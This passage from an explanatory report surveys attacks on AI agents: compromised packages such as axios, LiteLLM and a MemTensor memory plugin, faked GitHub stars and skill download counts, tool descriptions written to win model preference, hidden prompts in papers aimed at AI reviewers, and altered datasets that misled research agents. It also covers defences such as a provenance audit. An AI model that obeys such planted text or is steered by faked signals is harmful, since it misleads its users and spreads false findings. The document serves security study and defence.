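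Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, put typical downloads at over 100 million a week for one of the two affected release lines and 83 million for the other. At 100 million a week, about 1.7 million downloads would occur in an average window of that length. This gives an idea of how much traffic a package like axios gets in a single night, but it is not an estimate of infections, because many downloads are of older versions that projects have pinned.

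### LiteLLM, twice

LiteLLM, which many AI tools include, was compromised a week before axios. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, which offers a competing tool, puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM on PyPI that stole passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the theft of its publishing credentials to Trivy, a security scanner in its release process that attackers had compromised earlier.

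According to the notice, people could have received the bad versions without choosing LiteLLM, for instance through an agent framework that depended on it. Users of the official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image's dependencies were pinned to fixed versions.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. According to LiteLLM's notice, PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, and Dholakia and Jaff (2026) repeat this figure in *Security Townhall Updates*. NHS Digital, part of Britain's health service, reported in an alert that the quarantine came at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed or upgraded the package up to 16:00 to check their systems, which is safer whichever time is right.

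The number of victims is even less certain. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, but this AI-generated entry in an incident database is weak evidence without the original count.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process, with isolated environments and stricter checks. On 21 October attackers got through that too. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, set out what went wrong:

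- On 27 May someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental platform for running coding agents. Staff noticed quickly and removed it from view, but never revoked the key.
- The platform's agents only had to propose code changes on GitHub. To let them do this, LiteLLM had given the platform a credential with the full authority of the account that owned all its repositories.
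- On 10 October an attacker used the old key to get into the platform and take that credential, and later obtained credentials belonging to two engineers.
- A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in the office. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule, to publish fixes faster, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker posed as both.

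The approval rule for the release repository did block the attacker until they used the owner's authority to override it. Jensen and Wang concede that the same authority could also have removed the office-device rule, so keeping that rule might only have made the attack easier to notice.

The malicious release went out at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM froze it on PyPI at 13:23 and removed the Docker images at 14:20, after waking the people who had access to them. Pinned dependencies had protected Docker users in March, but this time they were exposed because the release itself was malicious. LiteLLM wrote in its follow-up that its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so the signature was genuine, as it had been at SolarWinds.

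Anyone who runs agents can also learn from this second case, because the attacker took a credential far more powerful than the agents' job required. Jensen and Wang do not report that any agent misbehaved or was tricked. Once inside, the attacker looked mainly for keys to paid AI models.

### Amazon links several attacks to one group

On 29 July 2026, a date that MeriTalk's *Amazon links North Korea to open source software attacks* confirms, Amazon attributed four npm compromises to a single group linked to North Korea. The security industry knows the group as Sapphire Sleet or BlueNoroff, among other names. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* lists the cases:

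| Package | Date | What Amazon reports |
|---|---|---|
| typo-crypto | March 2025 | Few downloads, probably a trial run |
| debug and chalk | September 2025 | Reached about one in ten cloud environments within two hours, by the security company Wiz's estimate |
| axios | March 2026 | Over 100 million weekly downloads |

Others had already blamed the group for axios, but the link to debug, chalk and typo-crypto was new. Amazon bases it on similar methods, reused code and traces of servers the attackers controlled, and rates its confidence as medium. That seems reasonable, since criminals can copy each other's code and methods. On 11 August Amazon amended the post to clarify that the attackers had deceived a maintainer in the debug, chalk and axios cases, but not in the typo-crypto case.

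Amazon believes the motive is money. By compromising a few popular packages, the group can reach thousands of organisations at once, which is much more efficient than attacking them separately. The group may also be interested in software for building agents. Cybersecurity Help's *Mastra AI supply chain attack linked to North Korean hackers* reports that Microsoft blamed the same group for the June 2026 compromise of Mastra, a toolkit for AI agents, through one maintainer's npm account.

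Amazon links XZ to these attacks and writes that the attackers "treated legitimacy as an asset to be spent once". That description fits XZ better than axios. Jia Tan spent two years earning a reputation, while the axios attackers spent two weeks taking over someone else's. This took much less work and gave them a better reputation, because it was real. A check on the publisher's track record, such as the searches Nealon ran on XZ, would have found nothing wrong with the axios maintainer.

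Amazon also describes packages that look harmless in the registry but depend on outside files or servers the attacker controls. By changing what those provide, the attacker can make every installed copy malicious without a new release. Pinning the package's version doesn't help, because the package itself hasn't changed. Moltbook's remote instruction file had the same weakness.

### MemTensor and the agent's memory

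In the cases so far, the malicious code targeted the computer, and it mattered little whether an agent was running on it. The compromise of MemTensor's packages on 23 September 2026 put malicious code inside an agent's normal working cycle.

MemTensor makes open-source memory software for language models and agents. One of its npm packages is a plugin that connects OpenClaw, the assistant behind Moltbook, to a memory service. The plugin fetches memories that seem relevant before the agent handles a prompt, and stores new ones after a run. According to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), attackers published three malicious versions of this plugin and one of MemoryOS, a related Python package. SafeDep, one of four security companies that analysed the attack, found that the attackers had obtained the publishing credentials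 from MemTensor's release process.

The bad plugin started its malicious program when the agent's gateway started, and again at each memory recall, when it also passed the program the user's prompt. In the Python package, the malicious code ran as soon as an application loaded the memory module. Its main purpose was to steal credentials for cloud services, code repositories and registries.

The timing matters because an agent with a memory may recall something for every task. An agent that works through a feed all day would keep triggering the code, whereas a person might install a package and rarely use it. Each trigger would expose a new prompt, which might contain private messages, business plans or anything else the user had asked about. The program also received the settings of its process, which often include passwords and access keys.

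Resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have helped here. The malicious code ran as part of the software around the model, so the model had no suspicious text to recognise or decision to make. In the notation from the survey of self-improving agents, the attacker changed the scaffold *Σ* directly instead of getting the agent to change it.

The published analyses describe theft and don't report that the code altered any memories. The attackers may have mainly wanted credentials and picked a memory plugin because it runs where credentials are plentiful. But code that runs during recall could also influence what the agent does next, since the agent uses what it recalls to decide.

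林 (2026) reports in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, a Chinese-language summary of foreign reports, that the bad versions appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC and that the memory software had about 11,500 stars on GitHub. Stars show interest but not use, and there seems to be no public count of installations. The malicious program could also spread itself to other packages, although by 26 September nobody had seen it do so. Clean versions of the plugin came out between the bad ones, so two people who updated a few hours apart could have received different code. PyPI had quarantined its package by the time The Hacker News reported the attack, but the bad npm versions were still available. Users were advised to go back to the last version from before the attack and replace any credentials that might have leaked.

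### The dependency pattern

| Case | What users trusted | Known exposure | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The vendor's build process | Fewer than 18,000 customers | Over eight months until disclosure |
| node-ipc, 2022 | The real maintainer | Over a million weekly downloads, with harm limited to two countries | About a day |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Maintainers' publishing credentials | More than 500 packages | About a week, with later waves |
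| axios, 2026 | The lead maintainer's account | Over 100 million weekly downloads | About three hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publishing credentials and a security scanner | Over 95 million monthly downloads | 40 minutes or three hours |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The vendor's release process | No reliable count | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI, 2 hours 40 on Docker |
| MemTensor, 2026 | The vendor's release process | No public count | At least several hours |

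The victims in these cases installed a known package from its normal source or accepted an update, which is generally recommended security practice. The malicious code then had whatever access they had already given the real software. Attackers who reach an agent this way get the permissions its operator granted, and perhaps its prompts too, without having to post anything for it to read.

Registries and maintainers now often remove bad releases within hours, which helps people who update rarely more than it helps agents. The bad axios versions were available for 174 minutes. An agent that worked every eight hours, as yoyo did in the spring of 2026, and installed the newest version of its dependencies each time would have had about a 36% chance of installing one. A developer who updated once a month at a random time would have had about a 0.4% chance, and an agent that updated every hour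 would certainly have installed one.

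## Can the signals an agent uses to rank sources be faked?

Most of the attackers in the cases above took over something people already used. An attacker who publishes a new package, skill or paper has to get it noticed first, and that depends largely on ranking signals such as stars, downloads and votes.

People and agents rely on these signals because examining everything would take too long. The AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as a year earlier (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). One agent that spent five minutes on each paper would need about 100 days. A GitHub project's star count takes almost no time to read, and it is somewhat informative because most people star projects they like or want to find again. But it is a rough guide even when everyone is honest. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake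 Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which stars correlated only moderately with actual use.

A star count becomes a less reliable signal once people can profit from a high one. Some investors look at stars when they judge start-ups, and some developers use them to impress employers, so a market in fake stars has developed. Fake stars cost no more for a bad project than for a good one, so the more people buy them, the less the count reflects quality. The social scientist Donald Campbell stated a general law that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The thumbs-up votes that help pick yoyo's tasks are subject to the same pressure.

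### Fake stars on GitHub

StarScout, a program by He and colleagues, searched the records of 326 million stars that GitHub users gave between July 2019 and December 2024. It looks for accounts that star a single repository and do almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that star the same repositories at around the same time. It flags a group of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories if each repository received stars from at least half of the accounts within a 30-day period.

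Innocent users sometimes fit these patterns, and sellers' accounts also seem to star famous projects as cover. StarScout therefore has a second stage, which keeps a repository only if suspected stars make up more than 10% of its total and, in at least one month, it received more than 50 of them and they outnumbered its other stars. The first stage found 6.0 million suspected stars on 26,254 repositories, and the second reduced these to 3.81 million stars on 18,617 repositories, from about 301,000 accounts.

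StarScout's error rate is only partly known. It caught 81% of the 847 repositories and 76% of the 15,672 accounts in a malware campaign that was already documented. Nobody outside GitHub can easily check whether a given star is honest, so the researchers couldn't measure false alarms directly and instead checked what had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. About 90% of the flagged repositories were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. This suggests that most of the repositories were flagged correctly, but GitHub also removes repositories for other reasons, such as piracy. He and colleagues point out that even 99% precision would leave about 180 repositories wrongly flagged.

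The suspected stars that remained after the second stage are a little over 1% of all stars, but they are concentrated where an agent might look. One in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars in July 2024 had a fake star campaign, so an agent that searched for newly popular projects by raw star count would have found many of them. But only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with fake star campaigns ever appeared on GitHub's Trending page, according to an archive that covers five programming languages, so GitHub's algorithm seems to filter out most artificial popularity.

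Fake stars were followed by a small, brief increase in real ones. In the researchers' statistical model, 1% more fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, followed by a slight decline. By comparison, 1% more real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month. These are correlations, and a project that buys stars may do badly for other reasons.

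An attacker may need only a short boost. Most of the flagged repositories were probably malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and 84% were active for less than ten days. The study examines GitHub users' responses rather than agents', but agents that check frequently would probably be exposed to short-lived repositories, as they are to short-lived bad releases.

### Two test skills on ClawHub

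ClawHub is the main registry of skills for OpenClaw agents. In early 2026 it showed each skill's download count and used it to rank search results. Two teams of security researchers each inflated the count for a skill of their own to see who would install it.

The first case was in January, when Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, used fake downloads to raise the count for his own OpenClaw skill to more than 4,000, which put it at the top of the download chart. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes the skill, which promised to help users think like Elon Musk but, when used, displayed a harmless message telling them they had been hacked. The technology news site The Stack reported that developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment. Neither report gives the number of real downloads. O'Reilly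 told 404 Media that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had responded well and started releasing fixes.

By March the registry had the protections that O'Reilly had found missing from its download counter, but researchers at the security company Silverfort found another flaw. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a skill that offered to manage email and meetings in Outlook and sent Silverfort each user's name and network domain. An inflated download count put the skill first in its category. It ran about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and the registry fixed it in less than 24 hours. Silverfort doesn't mention any change to how downloads affect the ranking.

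One agent could have run the skill many times, so the 3,900 runs may represent fewer than 3,900 installations. Silverfort describes users finding and installing the skill, and doesn't report how many agents, if any, chose it without being told to. O'Reilly's results are also about developers. Both experiments therefore mainly show that people treat popularity as a sign of safety.

In a separate test, Silverfort asked its own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent searched ClawHub, which returned each skill's name and summary with a score based partly on downloads. It picked Silverfort's skill and explained that this one had the highest score. This is direct evidence that a fake count can feed into an agent's decision, but it comes from one agent making one choice. Silverfort reports no comparison in which the skill had its true count, so the agent might have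 picked it for its description anyway. The company also uses the result to promote its own plugin for checking skills.

### How models choose between tools

Controlled experiments give a better idea of which cues influence a model. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools that did the same thing and edited the description of one. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the model used each tool correctly. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) ran similar tests on two small OpenAI models and fixed most of the hypotheses and analysis in advance.

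The table's GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B columns come from Faghih and colleagues and show the edited tool's use as a multiple of its rival's. The other two columns come from Wang and show the percentage-point change in the share of trials in which the model picked the tool.

| Cue | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of promotion together | Over 11 times | Over 11 times | +44 | +43 |
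| Claim to be the best | 4.4 times | 3.2 times | +31 | +39 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.3 times | 1.8 times | – | – |
| Claim of popularity with users | About 1.3 times | About 1.0 times | +18 | +16 |
| Famous name or expert endorsement | 1.1 to 1.4 times | About 1.0 times | +7 | +24 |
| First place, with identical descriptions | 5.9 times | Second tool never used correctly | +72 | +72 |

Boasting increased a tool's use much more than claims of popularity did. GPT-4.1 used a tool with a claimed 1,000 GitHub stars only 1.18 times as often as its rival, and a claim of 10,000 had no greater effect. Wang found that a checkable specification helped a tool about as much as a single superlative did. The effects of single kinds of praise are less certain than the table suggests, because only the combined praise still had a clear effect when Wang repeated the test on three held-out kinds of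 task.

Position in the list also had a large effect in Wang's tests. GPT-5.4-nano picked a plain tool in first place 76% of the time and a tool with combined praise in second place 98% of the time. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 86% and 82%. A high count may therefore help an attacker twice, because it puts the skill at the top of search results and the model then favours whatever comes first. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred second place in an earlier, exploratory round of Wang's experiments, and picked the first tool in only 21% of trials. It also barely responded to any single kind of praise.

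A preference between two equivalent tools does little harm, unless one of them is malicious. Wang also tested cases in which the praised tool couldn't do the job. Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when the problem was a number, such as a file size limit that was too low, combined praise raised GPT-5.4-nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51%, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 0% to 21%. Praise seems to have had more influence when checking the tool's suitability took some arithmetic.

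Registries could prevent some of this. When Wang listed limits in separate fields and removed the sales text, GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool in 88% of trials, up from 49%. Most of that gain reversed the effect of the praise, since the model had scored 84% with ordinary descriptions without praise. In the exploratory round, a "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models. A warning in the operator's instructions changed only one model's behaviour. Wang also recommends listing tools in random order.

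These experiments cover small or older models, and Wang calls the main results provisional until a final check of the phrases is complete. The experiments mostly test what a provider writes about its own tool. A count that the registry itself displays might influence an agent more, as it did with Silverfort's agent. In an exploratory test by Wang, adding star ratings to the listings reduced the promoted tool's share by 13 to 42 points across five models, which suggests that models take such scores into account. Neither study tested how agents respond when outsiders inflate a registry's own figures.

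A model may also have its own preferences. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that models choose among similar tools mainly by description, but some bias remained even after most of the meaningful text was removed. Extra training on material that favoured one tool explained only part of the bias.

### Papers with hidden text for AI reviewers

Some authors have tried to influence the models that judge academic papers by adding text that human readers can't see. The newspaper Nikkei Asia reported the practice in July 2025. Lin (2025) then searched the preprint server arXiv and found 18 such papers, described in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three outlined the favourable review they wanted. Searches of four other preprint servers and of published papers found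 no others. Lin considers 18 a minimum, because authors could include the text during review and remove it before making a paper public.

Some people defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by letting a model do their work. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap could have used an instruction that didn't benefit the author.

The practice has since reached a journal. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found hidden text in a figure in a preprint. The journal version didn't contain it, which fits Lin's suspicion that authors remove such text before publication. In another case, a biomechanics journal published a paper with the hidden text still in it. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, has retracted the paper for breaching editorial policies, according to Times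 Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

Such text matters only if models influence reviews, and they increasingly do. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites a Pangram Labs estimate that AI fully generated about 21% of the official reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

The effectiveness of hidden text depends on the model and on the instruction the text contains. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested an instruction that authors had used in real preprints and could not conclude that it was effective, because the model already gave the paper a very high rating without it. Lin found that hidden text made no difference when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that general requests for praise raised ratings only modestly. A more specific instruction led GPT-4o-mini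 to give nearly 57% of papers a perfect score, while GPT-5-mini was considerably more resistant.

Hidden instructions still work on newer models. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 conference papers and found that such instructions raised many low-scoring papers to acceptance-level scores, though susceptibility varied sharply between model families. The design of the reviewing system may also help. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), planted text changed one system's scores only a little, possibly because a second model that never saw the text wrote the overall assessment.

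Conferences and publishers mostly agree that hidden text should be banned, but they disagree on whether reviewers may use AI. ICLR's 2026 policy classifies hidden instructions as research misconduct. According to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), guidelines in South Korea now ban them too. ICML, another large machine learning conference, prohibited reviewers from using language models in 2025, then allowed some use in 2026 under a two-policy system. When Lin checked in July 2025, the publisher Elsevier banned AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. AAAI gave every 2026 submission an official AI review, without a score, alongside the human reviews.

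Lin also recommends that journals compare the text stored in a file with the text visible in an image of the page. Mismatches would reveal much of the hidden text before a model processed it.

### Better wording for the same research

Authors can also raise an AI reviewer's opinion of their paper with visible text. Some AI reviewers barely distinguish good papers from bad ones. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear acceptances. Two models that read only the text gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. When scores are this close, even a small artificial gain could move a weak paper past most of the others.

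Larger gains are possible. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, had a model rewrite only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers. They counted a rewrite as successful if its average rating from eight AI reviews rose by a statistically significant amount. Using the best of three rewriting strategies, they succeeded with about 38% of the papers. With three attempts at a 5% significance test, chance would produce success with at most 15% of papers, so it can't explain most of the successes. Among the successes, ratings rose by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The average over all 80 papers would be lower.

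In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) revised the presentation of whole papers but left the experiments, figures and results unchanged. Across three AI reviewers, 75.1% of the papers gained at least one point out of 10, and the average gain was 1.21 points. Drawing attention to a paper's strengths worked better than answering criticism, which often backfired. Clearer writing deserves some credit, but ordinary polishing had much less effect than changing how the reviewer interpreted the work.

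Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, tested two AI reviewers on real submissions and found that they favoured prestigious institutions and penalised cautious wording. An agent with the same preferences would tend to pass over careful authors at little-known universities, even if nobody was trying to manipulate it.

These studies asked models to review papers for conferences or journals, usually with the full text. None tested an agent that chose its own reading from a feed. Such an agent may look only at titles and abstracts when deciding what to read, which would give a rewritten abstract more influence than it had in these tests. The studies also didn't test whether agents give too much weight to citation counts when they choose papers.

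Rules against hidden text don't cover this kind of rewriting. Yang and colleagues point out that their edits are visible, fall within normal academic practice and break no current conference policy.

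## Can false data mislead a research agent without any hidden instructions?

The rewritten papers in Yang and colleagues' study kept their real results, but an agent can also come across false results in a dataset or document that looks ordinary and contains no instructions.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, argue that defences against prompt injection aren't enough for a research agent, because its job is to draw conclusions from data. They tested this in a closed environment with invented products. When attackers' pages included a command to AI readers, the agents ranked the attackers' product first in at most 5% of reports. Pages that contained no commands but influenced what the agents looked into succeeded in 16% to 28% of reports. A filter that searched for commands removed every page that had one and let all the others through.

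### Ordinary questions and altered datasets

The tobacco industry paid for research that cast doubt on the harms of smoking. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) asked whether someone could now get a similar result for much less money by posting an altered dataset and waiting for honest scientists' AI agents to use it. They call this indirect data poisoning because the attacker never has access to the agent or the scientist's request.

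The researchers tested three commercial agents on five topics: immigration and fertility in Europe, discrimination in hiring, traffic stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars in California, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. For each topic, they made two false versions of a real dataset. One contradicted a finding that the real data supported, and the other exaggerated it. The agents could find only one version at a time.

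Each topic also had three prompts, ranging from one neutral sentence to a long request for critical analysis. None mentioned a dataset, and the author who wrote them did not alter the data. Five repeats of every combination made 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 450 runs.

The researchers stored the false data in private repositories on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework to keep it off the public internet. The agents searched these platforms through a tool the researchers had built, which listed the private datasets alongside public ones and made them look the same. The files are still password-protected.

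### Half the runs went wrong

The agents retrieved the altered data in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56%, the attack fully succeeded, meaning false findings reached the agent's report with no caveat or sign of suspicion. In another 9.78%, they reached the report, but the agent added a caveat or noticed something was wrong. A language model scored the runs, and its scores agreed well with those of a researcher who checked 45 runs.

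False statistics alone are enough for a report to count as a full success, so some of these reports may not have stated the false conclusion itself. The share that did state it, with or without a caveat, was 61.33% under the shortest prompt and 26.67% under the critical prompt.

The agents flagged a problem in only 27 of the 450 runs (6%). They blamed poor methods or reporting errors in 23 of these and recognised deliberate manipulation in the other four. The critical prompt didn't reliably improve detection, but it did help, partly because the agents found the altered data less often and partly because they more often judged the data unsuitable for the analysis the prompt asked for.

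| Agent | Model | Attack fully succeeded | Agent flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 31.3% | 11.3% |

Full success ranged from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for AI and motivation. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest the agents did better on self-driving cars and fertility because some prompts on those topics drew attention to problems with the evidence. Research on AI and motivation is new and its findings conflict, so the agents may have had little reason to doubt a surprising result.

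The attack succeeded at least partly in 58.22% of runs with exaggerated data and 60.44% of runs with contradictory data, a difference that chance could easily explain. The same question led to opposite answers depending on the data, so the agents were probably not just repeating what they already believed.

### Doubting the authentic data

Agents that had both the real and the altered dataset sometimes criticised the methods behind the real data while accepting the altered data. One agent claimed that the altered dataset came from a pre-registered study, meaning one whose researchers had published their plan in advance. Another claimed that a peer-reviewed paper cited the altered dataset, when it actually cited the real one. Gyevnár and colleagues don't report how often agents made these kinds of errors.

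Other experiments have found that access to accurate records often doesn't protect an agent from false ones. In the benchmark *DRNOISE* (2026), agents had to work out answers from several records, such as delivery logs and supplier lists. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer directly. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that had done well without it. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, although it retrieved at least one truthful record in every task. Its average number of searches per task also dropped from 7.1 to 4.5. When the researchers gave it all the records at once, along with the false document, it got 91% right, so it could evaluate the evidence but usually stopped searching too early.

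Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave research agents false documents on 100 tasks. A single false document raised the average share of reports that adopted the false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%, and more documents raised it only a little further. A document's position in the search results made almost no difference, whereas list position strongly affects which tools models choose.

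Before the experiment began, the same study asked five models with access to search to check these documents, and all five classified every document as misleading. Three of the five also powered the agents that were later misled. These models could apparently identify the false documents when asked to check them, but didn't do so while working on a larger task.

### A persona and an audit

If so, telling an agent to check its data should help. Gyevnár and colleagues tested two ways to do this in another 450 runs, all with the shortest prompts. They changed nothing in a third of the runs, gave the agent a scientist persona that described it as honest, critical and statistically rigorous in another third, and combined the persona with a provenance audit in the rest.

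In the audit, the agent checks whether credible papers cite the dataset, whether its stars, downloads and citations suggest that people trust it, whether simple statistics reveal anomalies, whether it agrees with related datasets, and whether someone may have manipulated it on purpose. The agent then combines the answers into an overall assessment.

| | No remedy | Persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
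| Agent used the altered data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Attack succeeded at least partly | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Attack fully succeeded | – | 16.67% | 0% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

With the persona alone, agents used the altered data about as often as before, but were more likely to add caveats or leave the false result out of their conclusions. The audit made many agents reject the data before analyzing it.

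With the audit, the attack never fully succeeded, although agents still used the altered data in 60 runs (40%). In 13 of these, the false findings reached the report with a caveat or some suspicion. In the other 47, either the agent recognised the manipulation or the false data didn't affect its results. The audit therefore prevented unqualified false reports, but it didn't keep false data out of the agent's work. This matters more for an agent that stores its intermediate results than for one that only delivers a report.

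The audit also rejected real datasets in three cases, all because of genuine anomalies in the data, which is a small drawback for this much protection. The three agents missed different alterations, so combining them caught more. At least one of the three flagged the altered data in 96% of the audited cases, though rejecting data whenever any one agent flags it would presumably reject more real data too.

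It's less clear which parts of the audit matter. Disagreement with related datasets was the best predictor of a high-risk rating, followed by statistical anomalies. But the agent based that rating on its own answers to the five checks, so this mainly shows how it weighed them. The researchers didn't test the audit with individual checks removed. The popularity check is probably the weakest, because stars and downloads can be bought or faked.

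Despite its name, the provenance audit requires the agent to judge data from indirect signs rather than a verifiable record of origin. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties could certify datasets instead, at least in fields where data are hard to collect and easy to invent.

In other studies, more general instructions have helped less. An instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score on *DRNOISE* from 12 to 28 correct answers out of 100. Guidance to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised the score to 67, but the researchers had written that guidance with this trap in mind. Zhu and colleagues tried a verification prompt, a second agent that checked the finished report, and both together. Without these defences, one of their agent systems adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. With both, it did so in 15% to 62%.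 The second agent searched the same sources as the first, so it could find the same false document and accept it.

### Would it work outside the experiment?

The repositories were real, but the researchers told the agents to try the special search tool before the wider web, which may have made the false data easier to find. In some runs without this instruction, the agents still looked for datasets, but this doesn't establish that they would have found the altered ones. The 84.22% retrieval rate is therefore the figure least likely to hold elsewhere. Once an agent had retrieved the altered data, the attack fully succeeded about 59% of the time (223 of 379 runs), and this rate depends less on the search tool.

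The 450 runs also used only ten altered datasets, two for each topic. All were tables, and all the topics were social questions on which experts disagree or the evidence is still developing. Agents may have firmer expectations in physics or medicine, although false data in a specialised field could be harder to spot. The small number of datasets also limits what we can conclude from the audit's perfect score. Even if its 150 runs had been fully independent, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5%.

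No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with later models. Their results might differ, since Codex was fully misled half as often as Gemini CLI. But in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the model with the highest score on a general capability index did worst of the three in only one of the two agent systems. In the November 2026 experiment by Luo and colleagues, the attack without commands succeeded in up to 47.5% of runs with one recent model and at most 7.5% with another, although both resisted planted commands well. A newer model may be safer, but good general performance or resistance to prompt injection wouldn't be enough to show it.

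The most important missing test is whether the audit works against an attacker who knows about it. Gyevnár and colleagues tested the audit only on data they had altered without it in mind, and they left more advanced attackers out of the study. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks on research agents and related systems, 14 of which evaluated a defence, and found almost no tests in which the attacker knew the defence and adapted to it.

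The few existing results are mixed. Luo and colleagues designed a defence that labels information the agent found by following up a single source. It reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to 15%, but only from 18.8% to 17.5% when the attack was adapted to the defence. In a much narrower system for answering questions about building regulations, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found that attackers who knew the defence did no better than those who didn't. But only one of its three adapted attacks was tested against the layer it was meant to evade. Neither study provides much evidence about the five-part audit, so the audit's zero should count as a result against unprepared attackers.

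An audit also needs reliable evidence to check against. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave data-analysis agents plausible but wrong results from their tools, which reduced task success by 26 to 39 percentage points in their main tests. Retrying helped when only the first result was wrong. When later results could be wrong too, some agents checked and still adopted the false answer. A source can also mislead without containing anything false. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) found that search agents sometimes answer a question with accurate evidence about a similar one. An audit for manipulated data would give no reason to reject that evidence.

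### The agents didn't choose their questions

The altered data changed the agents' conclusions about fertility or hiring, which is evidence that outsiders can steer what an agent concludes. But a person had already chosen the topic in all 450 runs of the main experiment, so the study does not show whether outsiders can also steer what an agent chooses to study.

Luo and colleagues come closer to addressing that question. In 72% to 88% of the runs with their command-free attack, the agent went on to search for something the attackers had introduced. But it was still working on a request to compare products, so the attackers influenced how it pursued an assigned question. A feed-driven agent also chooses which question to pursue, perhaps because of a surprising result in a dataset it has just found, and none of these experiments gave an agent that choice.

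## What happens when an agent keeps what it has read?

A research agent that accepts a false dataset may spoil only one report. If it also saves the finding to memory, the error can appear in work on other subjects, long after the dataset has disappeared.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, give a short rule for agents whose model stays fixed while their memory changes:

*M*ⱼ₊₁ = *F*(*M*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ)

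The agent's memory at the start of session *j* is *M*ⱼ, and everything that happens in that session, including the web pages the agent opens, is *C*ⱼ. A procedure *F* turns the two into the memory for the next session, so whoever wrote one of those pages has supplied part of *F*'s input. After two sessions the memory is *F*(*F*(*M*₀, *C*₀), *C*₁), so something from the first session survives for as long as *F* keeps it. The agent also consults *M*ⱼ while it works, so old notes affect what happens in the session and therefore which new notes it makes.

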